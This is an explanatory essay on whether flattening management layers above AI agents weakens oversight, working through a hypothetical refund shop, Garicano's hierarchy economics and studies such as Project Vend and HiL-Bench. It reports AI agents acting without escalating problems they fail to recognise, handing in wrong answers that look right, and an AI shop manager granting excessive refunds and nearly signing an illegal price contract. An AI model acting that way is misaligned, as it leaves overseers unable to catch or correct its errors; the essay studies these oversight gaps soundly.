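# Does removing the middle layers between executives and AI agents weaken oversight?

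## What middle managers do, and what changes when agents do the work

A middle manager is a manager who also has a boss. Large companies usually have several levels of middle managers between the people who do the work and the executive at the top, and many companies have cut some of those levels over the past few years. During the same period, companies have started giving work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. As a result, some firms now have an executive with many agents below and few people in between. Whether anyone still supervises those agents properly depends a good deal on what the departed managers used to do.

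A layer is one level of people, or of software doing their job, between the work and the top executive. Delayering, or flattening, means removing layers. This usually widens each remaining manager's span of control, which is the number of people or agents that the manager directly supervises.

### Three jobs in a refund department

In a hypothetical online shop, AI agents handle 10,000 refund requests a day (all numbers for this shop are made up). When a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, an agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and either pays or refuses. Four refund managers supervise the agents and report to a head of operations, who is also responsible for warehouses and couriers.

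Part of a middle manager's job is to filter information on its way up. Nobody can read 10,000 decisions a day, so the head of operations gets a paragraph saying that refunds on one kettle have tripled because the lid cracks in transit, and that the supplier is changing the box. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia, think this is most of what management is for. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, they describe a traditional manager as someone who knows what the team is doing and relays it up and down the chain. They trace this arrangement to the Roman army, which put a leader over every eight soldiers and a centurion over every ten such groups because, they argue, one person can manage only about three to eight others.

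Filtering can go wrong. A refund manager who wrote the rule that is now losing the shop money may leave that rule out of the paragraph. An article from the United Nations University criticizes how information is simplified and "politically processed at every stage" on its way up.

The managers also deal with exceptions, which are cases that the worker or agent cannot or may not settle alone. Say the shop lets its agents pay out up to $200. One customer wants $900 back for a coffee machine, and another says her refund went to her ex-husband's card. The agents escalate both cases to a manager. Escalation means passing an exception up to someone with more knowledge or authority. If 2% of requests are exceptions, the managers receive 200 a day, or fifty each. They settle 192 and send the remaining eight to the head of operations.

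Managers can also catch errors that nobody reports. Suppose the shop changes its returns policy from thirty days after the order to thirty days after delivery, but the agents go on counting from the order. The wrong refusals look routine, so no agent escalates them, and most of the refused customers don't pursue the matter. But a manager who reads some of the closed cases has a good chance of finding the problem. If 300 of the day's 2,000 refusals are wrong, a random sample of fifty will contain seven or eight of them on average. Escalation can't replace this checking, because an agent can only escalate a problem it recognises.

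Managers can also do all this badly or repeat each other's work. In a September 2024 memo to Amazon staff, chief executive Andy Jassy complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and a growing number of managers who felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. He argued that most of the company's decisions are reversible, so people should make them faster and with less process. Jassy did not report how often those reviewers caught mistakes, which we would need to know to judge whether their reviews were a waste of time.

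### Why counting direct reports does not measure oversight

The important quantity for supervision is oversight bandwidth, the number of cases an overseer can judge in a given time without exceeding a stated error rate. A refund manager who spends six minutes on each exception can judge eighty in an eight-hour day. If the shop tolerates one wrong decision in twenty and the manager stays within that limit, the manager's bandwidth is at least eighty a day. At three minutes each, the same manager could get through 160, but if one in ten of those decisions is wrong, 160 is too many to count as the manager's bandwidth.

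Span of control, the number of agents a manager oversees, is different from the number of cases those agents escalate, and one can rise while the other falls. A manager with four agents that each escalate fifty cases a day receives 200 cases. A manager with forty agents that each escalate one case a day receives 40, a fifth as many, despite having ten times the span.

Managers also don't spend the whole day managing. Harter's *Span of Control*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 97% of US managers do some work of their own besides leading others, and that this takes up a median of 40% of their time. At that rate, the refund manager could handle forty-eight exceptions a day instead of eighty, two fewer than the fifty that arrive, even before checking any closed cases for errors. An overloaded manager would probably drop those spot checks first, because each exception has a customer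 waiting and an unreported error doesn't.

Gallup is interested in employee engagement, and Harter finds that a manager's ability and habit of giving weekly feedback matter more to it than team size. Engagement is very different from catching errors, but it too can't be determined from the org chart.

### How agents differ from staff

The agents described so far could almost have been clerks, but the first difference is speed. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent running continuously acts between the times a person checks on it, so by the time somebody notices a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past. In the refund shop, a policy misread on Monday morning produces 1,500 wrong refusals by Friday evening.

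The supervisor's task also depends on the number of agents. Foster argues that a person can watch one agent in detail, but with hundreds must choose which ones to check. Someone has to write rules for when an agent should stop and ask, weighing the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible mistake. The agent may itself have to judge whether a case meets those rules. Employees have to make that judgement too, but they can ask the person at the next desk if they are unsure.

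Colleagues also help expose each other's mistakes. A hundred clerks will misread a new returns policy in different ways, and sooner or later two of them will notice that they disagree. A hundred agents running on the same AI model are liable to misread it in the same way at the same time, so no disagreement would reveal the mistake. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents or checkers make together because they share a cause, such as the same model.

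An agent can also easily go wrong without any single step looking wrong. Foster describes failures that build up from a series of decisions, each reasonable given what came before. Most bad projects run by people go wrong this way too, but someone who checks an agent's steps one at a time could approve them all and still miss the failure.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real case similar to the refund shop. The AI company had one of its Claude models run a small shop for its staff. The model gave away too much, so for the second phase the company put an AI manager above it, with targets to enforce and the power to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of those cost the shop the entire sale. The AI manager turned down more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved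 about eight times as many. The manager and the shopkeeper were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic attributes the manager's failings to its running on the same model as the shopkeeper, which gave it many of the same blind spots. The numbers are weak evidence because they come from one tiny shop, with 2025 models and customers who often tried to trick it. Better prompts fixed some of the problems. Making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before quoting them also fixed some, and it helped more than having a manager did.

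One large advantage of agents as subordinates is that their work leaves records. A manager can't look up what a clerk was thinking months ago. Where the work already happens in software, as Dorsey and Botha say it does at Block, anyone with the time can review the decisions, plans and code.

### Three changes that go by one name

"Flattening" covers at least three different things, and people tend to slide between them.

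A company can have fewer managers over people who use agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, reports that Meta's new applied AI engineering division has fifty employees for every manager. With so many employees per manager, the engineers get less oversight, but they presumably still read what their agents produce.

A company can also put an executive directly over agents. In the refund shop, all four managers leave and the head of operations takes on the 200 daily exceptions. Clear examples are hard to find. The nearest comes from *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025), which quotes Rob Levin, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, as saying that two or three people at one client can manage 50 to 100 agents, or about 17 to 50 each. This span of control doesn't show how many cases reach those people or how well they judge them, and Levin did not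 describe them as executives. Nick South of the consultancy BCG told Nolan that he expects the human layer directing the agents to grow.

A company can also replace the human layer with software, as Block intends to. In an essay published weeks after Block cut 40% of its staff (Munis, 2026), Dorsey and Botha propose an AI system that uses the company's records to keep a continuously updated picture of the whole business and gives every employee the context that a manager used to supply. They see no need for a permanent middle layer. People would still make ethical decisions, handle novel situations and decide matters where a mistake could destroy the company. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will likely fail before they work.

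This handles the filtering, at least on paper, and leaves some of the exceptions with people, but errors that nobody reports get much less attention. The essay keeps three roles for humans: specialists who build and run the systems, people who own a particular problem, and "player-coaches" who do the work while developing colleagues. None of these roles has checking the system's decisions as its stated job. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) describes a similar move at the internet company Cloudflare, which cut about 20% of its workforce, most of them people whom its chief executive called "measurers". He counted middle managers as measurers, but also internal auditors, whose job is to find what nobody has reported.

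### How far flattening has gone

The best figures for small firms come from the payroll company Gusto. *The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) followed 8,500 firms with two to 500 employees and counted anyone with at least one direct report as a manager. These firms had 3 to 3.5 non-managers per manager in 2019 and nearly six by the third quarter of 2024.

AI probably explains little of that. The ratio started climbing sharply in early 2023, when inflation and high interest rates had companies looking for savings. Terrazas found that information and professional services firms, where one would expect AI tools to make the most difference, added less than one person per manager over the five years. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* similarly suggests that big technology companies are making the cuts to save money, partly to pay for AI.

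Amazon's target, the best known among large employers, was to have at least 15% more individual contributors per manager by the end of March 2025. CEO Andy Jassy said that month that the company had already exceeded it, according to Fortune (2025). For a manager with eight people, a 15% increase adds only about one more.

Harter reports that the average number of direct reports per US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The median barely changed, staying at about six. The 13% of managers who now have 25 or more direct reports pull the average up.

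The newest figures are surveys of opinion, which deserve less trust. Lagonsin (2026), in *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure*, covers an October 2026 survey by the software vendor Betterworks, in which 47% of 521 US and UK leaders said that managers have larger teams than three years ago. In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, which Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*, reported the same month, 38% expected AI to mean fewer middle managers. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. (The people answering were leaders, so perhaps that isn't shocking.)

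As of June 2026, Goldman called flattening "far from mainstream", even though 41% of employees in a Korn Ferry survey said their company had trimmed management layers. The biggest changes were at technology-forward companies with the digital systems to support them. Most of the figures above therefore describe managers supervising more people, and only a small and unusual group of firms has gone much further.

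### What the disagreement is about

No published study appears to have measured how well people supervise agents before and after a company removes the layer of managers above the agents. Without such a study, people commonly give three answers to whether oversight gets worse. The first is that the person at the top ends up with more decisions than anyone can judge well. The second is that AI lets one person oversee far more than before, so the extra load is manageable. The third is that software can do the filtering and escalating, so most of the load never reaches that person.

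These answers differ on facts, and the refund shop shows which ones. When the four managers leave, someone or something else has to decide the 192 cases a day that they used to settle. Those cases might go up to the head of operations, or the shop might let its agents decide them, which is closer to what Jassy means by moving decisions to the front lines. If they go up, it matters how many cases one person can review in a day before the error rate rises. It also matters what the managers did with errors that nobody reported. Removing them is a loss if they found the misread returns policy, but not if they kept it out of the weekly summary.

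## The case that removing a layer overloads the person at the top

If the refund shop sends its departed managers' cases to the head of operations, that person will handle 200 exceptions a day instead of eight. In a 2000 paper, *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, the economist Luis Garicano explained why firms put a middle layer in place to absorb such cases. He was writing about human workers, but the arithmetic applies fairly easily to AI agents, and the case for overload depends on it.

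### Why the rare problems go up

A firm in Garicano's model is a group of people solving problems. Each production worker meets one problem per unit of time and produces something only if somebody can solve it. Some problems are far more common than others, and the model orders them from most common to rarest. F(z) is the share of all problems that a person can solve after learning everything up to point z in that order. Since the common problems come first, each further step adds less to that share.

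Each further step of knowledge costs the same to learn, however rarely the problems it solves occur. A worker with nobody to ask keeps learning until the next step would cost more than it earns, and leaves the problems beyond that point unsolved. The worker stops at the point z where f(z) = c. Here f(z) is how often problems at z occur, and c is the cost of learning one more unit.

Suppose the refund shop employs 200 human clerks instead of agents. Of the requests they get, 80% concern damaged parcels, 15% late returns, 4% disputed card payments and 1% organised fraud. If learning to handle each type takes a clerk as much effort as producing 5% of their output, a clerk working alone will learn to handle damaged parcels and late returns and leave the remaining 5% of requests unsolved.

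Now the shop hires five managers who know about disputed payments. They recover 4% of the output of 200 clerks, equal to the output of eight clerks, and the shop trains five people in disputed payments instead of 200. This is a knowledge hierarchy, an organisation in which those nearest the work settle common problems and pass rarer ones up. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014), a survey of the research that followed the 2000 paper, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg treat the whole point of this arrangement as being that expensive knowledge yields more when many people can draw on it.

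Asking for help also takes time. The helping cost, written h, is the time a superior spends on each problem passed up to them, whether or not they can solve it. Garicano assumes that only the person who answers spends this time, and that answering takes less time than doing the job.

Clerks should pass up the rare problems because helping takes managers' time. If the clerks learned to handle damaged parcels and disputed payments, and the managers learned to handle late returns, the clerks would pass up sixteen requests in every hundred. If the clerks learned late returns instead of disputed payments, and the managers learned disputed payments instead of late returns, everyone would have learned as much as before and the shop could solve the same requests. But the clerks would pass up only five in every hundred.

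Garicano argues that a person who can't solve a problem often can't tell who could. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe such workers as people who "don't know what they don't know". So although sending each hard request straight to the right specialist would be quicker, the clerk asks the next layer, and if nobody there knows, the question goes up again.

### How much work lands on each layer

All this gives a formula for the number of people each layer needs:

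bᵢ = h × b₀ × [1 − F(Zᵢ₋₁)]

Here b₀ is the number of production workers and bᵢ is the number of people in layer i, counting upwards from the workers. Zᵢ₋₁ is the combined knowledge of the layers below layer i, so F(Zᵢ₋₁) is the share of problems they solve and 1 − F(Zᵢ₋₁) is the share that reaches layer i. The formula multiplies the number of problems by the share that reaches layer i and by the time each one takes.

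If helping with a request takes half as long as handling a refund, the 200 clerks, who pass up 5% of requests, need 0.5 × 200 × 0.05 = 5 managers. The managers solve the disputed payments and pass up the 1% of all requests that involve fraud, which takes 0.5 × 200 × 0.01 = 1 director.

Suppose the shop removes the managers and changes nothing else. The 5% of requests that used to go to them now go to the director, who needs five times as many hours as before. In general, if a layer settles a share s of the cases that reach it, removing the layer multiplies the number of cases reaching the next layer up by 1/(1 − s), so removing a more effective layer puts a greater burden on the person above. The number of cases doubles if the managers settle half of theirs and grows tenfold if they settle 90%. At the refund shop, where the managers settle 192 of 200 cases, it grows 25-fold.

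Despite this, the total time spent on helping goes down. Managers used to spend time on cases they couldn't settle before passing them to the director, and now only the director spends time on those cases.

The director may also lack the knowledge to handle the requests, which could be a worse problem than the hours. In Garicano's best arrangement, the layers don't overlap in what they know, because it would be wasteful to pay a director to learn things that a manager already handles. The director in this example has learned only about fraud, but four out of five requests now concern disputed payments. A real director probably rose through the ranks and remembers something about disputed payments, but an executive who has never done the work would have to learn it while the queue grew.

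### A thousand agents and one executive

The same calculation works for a hypothetical company with 1,000 AI agents that each do 20 tasks a day, or 20,000 in total. Of these tasks, 5% become exceptions, so people have 1,000 cases to review each day, at three minutes per case. Seven managers settle 90% of the cases and pass the other 100 to one executive, who can settle them all.

| | With seven managers | Without them |
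|---|---|---|
| Cases the managers review each day | 1,000 (50 hours) | None |
| Cases the executive reviews each day | 100 (5 hours) | 1,000 (50 hours) |
| Total reviewing time each day | 55 hours | 50 hours |

With the managers in place, each one spends a little over seven hours a day on exceptions and the executive spends five. Removing them saves the company seven salaries and five hours of reviewing a day, which looks like an improvement if you consider only the total cost, but it leaves the executive with 50 hours of work to do in a day.

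At the old pace of three minutes per case, the executive could review 160 cases in an eight-hour day, leaving 840 unreviewed when the next thousand arrive. To review all of them, the executive could spend only about 29 seconds on each. This doesn't account for fatigue or for cases that arrive in bunches.

Hiring people to help the executive would recreate a layer of managers. The company could instead have several executives share the cases equally. The basic formula allows this, and the 50 hours become a little over six full-time jobs at the top. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg rule it out by also assuming that each firm has exactly one person at the top, on the grounds that chief executives have tacit knowledge and skills that are hard to replicate.

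The case for overload depends heavily on that assumption. It is plausible for decisions that only a few people can make, such as dropping a supplier or settling a lawsuit. It is much less plausible for a $900 refund on a coffee machine. Any competent person with the right permission could decide that, so a company that sends such refunds to its chief executive is creating the bottleneck itself.

A firm in the model would also never let the queue build up, because it chooses its size to fit the executive's eight-hour day. With one executive, no managers and the same exception rate, it would run 160 agents, which produce the 160 exceptions a day that the executive can handle. A real company that has just cut its managers to save money seems unlikely to switch off 840 of its agents as well.

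According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises because experts are scarce and mistakes can take a long time to show. Companies then have a reason to use unverified work and let the hidden risks build up. If that is right, an overloaded executive might check fewer of the cases while the agents' output stayed the same, and no long queue would form to reveal the overload.

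### When people have to check the AI's answers

In Garicano's model, workers either solve a problem or ask for help. They never hand in a wrong answer that looks right, which AI systems do. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the model. Its hypothetical firm has junior workers and senior experts, who stand in for middle managers because they handle exceptions and check quality. Juniors do the jobs they understand and consult an expert about the others.

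An AI system then takes over the easiest jobs. At a capability of 0.3, it does the easiest 30%. It gets some of them wrong, and a wrong answer can cost far more than the job was worth. The firm therefore has its juniors check all of the AI's output for errors before anyone uses it, which is called validation. A junior who finds an error redoes the job.

In one of the paper's examples, checking the AI's work takes 0.4 times as long as doing the job by hand, and redoing the job takes 0.8 times as long. Finding and fixing an error therefore takes 1.2 times as long as doing the job without AI. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each job it does still takes an average of 0.48 of a job's worth of junior time (0.4 for the check, plus a tenth of 0.8), so the firm saves about half. Consulting an expert takes half a job's worth of the expert's time. A finished job is worth 1, the base wage is 0.25,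 and the pay premium for knowledge is 0.8.

Juniors can check only what they understand. As the AI takes on harder jobs, the firm therefore has to hire juniors who know more. It can also afford to, because it needs fewer of them. These better juniors consult the experts less often. For a steady flow of one job per unit of time, the paper's formulas give these staff numbers:

| AI capability | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
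|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 5.84 |

The span of control narrows at first because the AI removes junior work faster than it removes questions for the experts. It later widens because the juniors know so much that they rarely ask. The span stays close to 3.25 until a capability of about 0.4 and returns to its starting level at about 0.59.

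However, the dip is under 4%, and the number of experts falls with each row of the table. The span narrows because the firm cuts juniors faster than experts, and no expert has extra work. So a narrower span is poor evidence of overload, at least when the AI does the juniors' jobs.

The result is very different when the AI answers the juniors' questions, which is closer to replacing managers with software. The firm can then hire cheaper juniors who know less, since they can ask the AI. These juniors need help on more jobs, and an expert has to check every job they complete with the AI's guidance. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a consultation takes 0.8 units of time, a check takes 0.3, and the error rate is 10%. Under their formulas, the firm's need for experts jumps from 0.28 to 0.48 per job, or 72%, when adopting the AI becomes profitable. It doesn't return to 0.28 until the AI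 can handle about 96% of the range of difficulty. The firm accepts the extra expert work because it saves more on junior wages.

Xu and colleagues also find that the load on experts can rise at first when AI helps juniors with harder jobs or helps experts answer faster, again because the firm responds by hiring juniors who know less.

Based on these results, the paper warns companies against flattening early. It predicts that demand for middle managers will hold steady or even grow in the early and intermediate stages, so a company that cuts them in anticipation of better AI risks bottlenecks in exception handling and quality control. The warning is well supported where the AI answers questions, but less so where it does the juniors' work, because the experts' hours then fall from the start.

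But even that depends on the company hiring better juniors. Before the company buys AI, the juniors in the first example understand the easiest 41% of jobs. If it keeps those juniors and buys an AI that does the easiest 80%, the juniors can't properly check about half of what the AI produces, so either the experts check that half or nobody does. In the same example, the company can do without any experts only if the AI handles about 99% of the jobs and gets fewer than 0.8% of them wrong.

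None of these figures come from real companies. The span in the table is the number of junior staff per expert, not the number of agents one person can supervise, so 5.84 doesn't imply a limit of six agents.

In the company with 1,000 agents, no one does the juniors' checking for most tasks. The seven managers review only the 1,000 cases that agents escalate, and the other 19,000 tasks go through without review. If the executive spent ten seconds on each of those, it would take another 53 hours a day. Xu and colleagues also assume that a check finds every error, which is optimistic for a ten-second look.

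### When removing a layer is still the right choice

The argument so far is about a firm that removes a layer and changes nothing else. A firm that behaved as Garicano assumes would choose the number of layers at the same time as how much the people in each layer know. When it dropped a layer, it would also make sure that the remaining people could handle more on their own.

Real firms seem to do something similar. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) sorted the staff of most French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007 into up to four layers by occupation, and used wages as a measure of knowledge. Firms that shrank and dropped a layer paid higher average wages in the layers they kept, mostly by changing who worked there rather than by giving raises. The staff in those layers tended to be more experienced.

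This fits the theory, although the study doesn't show that dropping the layer caused what happened. Those French firms were also shrinking, so they had less work to oversee, whereas a company that cuts managers while adding agents may have more.

There is also evidence that an extra layer can be worth paying for. Caliendo, Mion and colleagues found in *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (2020) that when a jump in demand or productivity led firms to add a management layer, they produced about 6% more from the same inputs. We can't conclude that removing a layer would lower productivity by 6%, and productivity doesn't measure how many errors the managers caught.

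Whether a firm should have fewer layers depends partly on whether technology makes it easier to learn or to communicate. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that when learning gets easier, workers can solve more problems themselves, so the firm needs fewer layers and each manager can have more people. Easier communication also lets each manager help more people, but it increases the number of layers. Because workers can ask for help more easily, the firm lets them know less, sends more problems up and adds managers to deal with them.

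AI might do both. For the company with 1,000 agents, a tool that summarised each case so well that the executive needed 18 seconds instead of three minutes would bring the day back to five hours with no managers at all. (How far this can go is limited if there is an attention floor, the part of a manager's time per worker or agent that better tools cannot remove, as *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) assumes.)

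The effect on learning could be much larger. A company has to train each of its thousand clerks, but if it runs a thousand agents on the same model, somebody can write down how to handle disputed payments once and give all of them the instructions. Garicano's firm has a hierarchy because teaching everyone everything is too expensive, and that reason is much weaker for agents. If better instructions cut the exception rate from 5% to 0.5%, the executive would face the same 100 cases a day as before, even without any managers. This seems to me the best argument against the overload case, although somebody still has to notice which instructions are missing, and at the moment that is often a manager.

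Better instructions also help only with cases that an agent doesn't know how to settle. However much it knows, an agent must still pass up cases it isn't allowed to settle, such as refunds above $200 at the shop. The company can raise the limit. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable uses customer-service agents with escalation thresholds that staff can adjust when they are short of people. Raising the limit shortens the queue, but it doesn't make the agents better at judging the cases they now keep.

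The exception rate could also rise if a company gives its agents bigger tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that gets stuck can search for the answer itself, which spares the person an interruption, or it can ask early and work on other parts of the task while it waits. The more other work the task contains, the less the agent loses by waiting, so it may ask sooner and take up more of the person's time.

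Garicano's model also leaves out incentives. Nobody in it delays a case to look important, hides a mistake from the boss or insists on reviewing work they can't improve, so it doesn't cover the managers Jassy complained about at Amazon. Suppose the seven managers settle only 10% of their cases instead of 90%. The executive then has 900 cases a day to review, which takes 45 hours. Removing the managers raises that to 1,000 cases and 50 hours, but it cuts total review time from 95 hours to 50. The executive was already overloaded because the managers settled so few cases. A company can calculate this settlement rate from its own records before it cuts anyone.

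The assumption that fits AI agents worst is that workers know when they are stuck. Garicano's workers always know when they don't have an answer, even if they don't know who does. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when they are stuck. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining quick. The agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those about the missing or muddled information.

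With all the information, the four models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When some was missing and they had to decide when to ask for it, they completed 4% to 24%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 61%. On the programming tasks, every model asked about fewer than half. Even for the most precise model, more than 40% of the questions addressed none of the gaps.

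Agents probably do better in everyday work than these results suggest, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that no agent could finish one without asking. The models date from early 2026, and newer versions now exist. Trinh, Luu and colleagues also note in a later write-up that more complete agent tools have appeared since the first tests. Training can help too, as a smaller model that practised asking got better at it, including on the kind of task it hadn't practised on.

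Even agents much better than these could miss many real exceptions without reducing the executive's workload. Suppose the 1,000 agents recognise half of the day's 1,000 real exceptions, and half of the cases they escalate are unnecessary. The executive still receives 1,000 cases and needs 50 hours to review them, but the agents never escalate the other 500 real exceptions.

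## The case that AI lets one person oversee far more

The executive who supervises 1,000 agents without managers would need 50 hours to review each day's escalations, because the agents escalate 5% of their 20,000 daily tasks and each case takes three minutes. People who believe one person can oversee a company like this expect more knowledgeable agents to escalate less often, and tools that collect and summarise the evidence to shorten each review. The agents' questions will also reach the executive without first waiting for a manager.

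### What a five-hour day requires

Suppose the executive can spend five hours a day on exceptions, as before the managers left. Total review time then has to fall tenfold, through either an exception rate of 0.5% or 18-second reviews. Reducing both by less also works and sounds much easier. With exceptions at 1.5% and one minute per review, the executive would review 300 cases a day in five hours.

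Small improvements in the agents go a long way. If reviews still take three minutes, this is how many agents one person can oversee in five hours a day:

| Share of tasks the agents settle alone | Exceptions per agent per day | Agents one person can oversee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 50 |
| 95% | 1 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 500 |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 5,000 |

An agent that settles 99.5% of its tasks without help gets only slightly more done than one that settles 95%, but one person can oversee ten times as many of them. One person could therefore oversee a very large number of agents if each needed help with only about one task in 200, which doesn't seem far-fetched for routine work such as refunds.

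Agents that know more would still have to refer cases they lack permission to settle to the executive. If there are 200 of those a day, reviewing them at three minutes each would alone take ten hours, so the executive would also have to halve the review time or give the agents more authority.

A direct line to the executive matters more for agents than for clerks because agents work faster. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI models process information 10 to 100 times faster than people. An agent that needs ten minutes for a task might wait all morning for a manager who only forwards its question to the executive.

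But sending cases straight to an executive saves time only if the executive has time to spare. In the standard model of a single queue, where cases arrive at random and a review takes three minutes on average, a case waits about five minutes on average if reviewing fills five hours of the executive's eight-hour day. If reviewing fills 7.6 hours, the average wait is 57 minutes.

### Who ends up making the decision

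The executive works a five-hour day in both a company with an exception rate of 0.5% and one with a review time of 18 seconds, but decides 100 cases in the first and 1,000 in the second. This fits Garicano's theory, in which workers make more decisions themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire and pass more of them up when communication is easier. In his original model, both changes let each manager oversee more people.

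Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, are less sure about communication. In their simpler version of the model, with one layer of managers, the number of workers per manager is

s = 1 / (h × [1 − F(z)])

Here h is the helping cost and F(z) is the share of problems that workers settle alone. Easier communication lowers h, which widens the span, but it also lowers F(z), which narrows it. If better summaries cut the executive's reviews from three minutes to one, the span triples as long as agents still ask about 5% of their tasks. If the company then has them ask about 15%, the span returns to its original size.

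Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturing firms in the US and seven European countries. Some firms had software that gave plant managers data from across the company, or computer-aided design and manufacturing tools for factory workers. These firms tended to leave more decisions to the people using the tools and to have wider spans. Firms with data networks, which make communication cheaper, left fewer decisions to workers and plant managers, and the effect on spans was unclear. The findings became stronger when Bloom and colleagues separated the effect of the technology from other differences between firms, using distance from the place where the software company SAP was founded and differences in telecommunication costs between countries.

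The study measured who made decisions, such as those about hiring and investment, not how good the decisions were. It also concerned people, whom a firm must train one at a time. A company can teach agents that share instructions all at once, so it has much less reason to leave them knowing less when asking for help becomes easier. A cautious executive might still lower the agents' spending limits once reviews become quick, which would send more cases to the executive even if the agents knew just as much as before.

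### Agents that know more than the staff they replace

Ide and Talamàs put AI agents into Garicano's hierarchy as workers and as experts. Firms in their model have at most two layers, with workers who attempt tasks and one "solver" who helps with those they can't do. The span formula above also applies here, so a solver can support more workers if the workers know more.

Whether AI widens a human expert's span depends on how the AI compares with the workers the expert supervised before. Ide and Talamàs distinguish "basic" AI, which can solve the same problems as people who were workers before AI arrived, from "advanced" AI, which can solve the same problems as people who were solvers. Advanced AI widens the span of everyone who remains a solver. Basic AI narrows the span of the most knowledgeable solvers, because they used to supervise the best human workers and now supervise agents that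 need help more often.

The change can be large. The paper's illustrations assume that answering a question takes half as long as doing a task, and that people's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete. Under its formulas, the top expert can support about 8.5 of the best human workers, who each solve 76% of problems. The same expert can support only 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems, but 13.3 agents that solve 85%. The expert earns more even with the weaker agents, because they cost much less than the people they replace. So a firm might well choose agents that need more supervision than its old staff did.

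Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise. People then do all the work and consult the AI when they get stuck. Output is lower than with autonomous agents because some of the available computing power goes unused, but the least knowledgeable people gain the most. Because firms are limited to two layers, anyone who uses the AI adviser cannot also consult a human expert. They note that if firms could have more layers, workers would ask the AI first and take only the remaining questions to a human expert, who could then support more workers.

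Advisory AI could therefore widen spans of control too, and it has a safeguard that isn't included in the model. A clerk who asks an AI system about a disputed payment reads the answer before acting on it and may notice that it makes no sense, whereas an autonomous agent acts without a person reading anything.

Because firms in the paper never have more than two layers, it can't show the effect of removing a middle one. In its model, as in Garicano's, workers also always know when they have failed. That assumption matters a great deal when exceptions are rare. If 0.5% of tasks become exceptions and the agents get another 2% wrong without noticing, the executive still sees only the 100 exceptions each day and not the 400 mistakes.

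### Predictions of very flat firms

Some writers expect companies' middle layers to shrink a great deal. The consultancy Deloitte predicts smaller "relay" layers because gathering, summarising and routing work will take less human effort, but it doesn't expect companies without bosses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* goes much further, suggesting that the firm "may collapse to a single Director" with a swarm of agents. The director would turn vague aims into limits for the agents to work within. Middle managers and coordinators would disappear because their work is easy to record and measure, which in this theory makes it easy to automate.

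However, in addition to the director, the same passage calls for human experts who audit the agents' output, look for hidden risks and accept liability for the results. The paper also predicts a market for insuring what AI agents do, so some of these experts could presumably work for outside companies. A firm with one employee might still depend on dozens of people to oversee its agents.

The supply of such people is another problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that experts learn to spot errors by doing routine work in junior jobs, and that automation removes those jobs. It suggests that simulated practice could train people instead, and that AI tools could help each expert check more. If it is right about the junior jobs, a company could do well with one director for years and then struggle to replace them.

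Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday", though he says he doesn't mean all decisions. His argument appears in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, an August 2026 excerpt from his book.

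Cheek's advice would shorten the executive's queue by having people make fewer decisions, without helping one person judge more of them. Leaving more decisions to the agents is sensible where they decide at least as well as a person would. Somebody has to check a sample of their decisions to know whether they do, and the executive's five hours don't include time for that.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) study when AI makes a flatter firm cheapest. In their model, a firm gives each task to whichever person or AI agent costs least, including a charge for risks such as errors and reputational damage. They show that AI can make the best hierarchy flatter but never deeper, provided the firm could remove a layer from any hierarchy deeper than the best all-human one without raising its costs.

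That condition nearly assumes the answer. If a layer's managers catch expensive errors, removing the layer raises costs and the condition fails. Banerjee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that AI flattens every firm, and their model doesn't cover how exceptions are escalated, which is the source of the overload.

They also show that a flatter firm needs wider spans on average to do the same amount of work. They average spans using the geometric mean, which for two levels is the square root of the product of the two spans. With seven managers, the 1,000-agent company has a span of seven at the top and about 143 below, so the average is about 32, compared with 1,000 without the managers.

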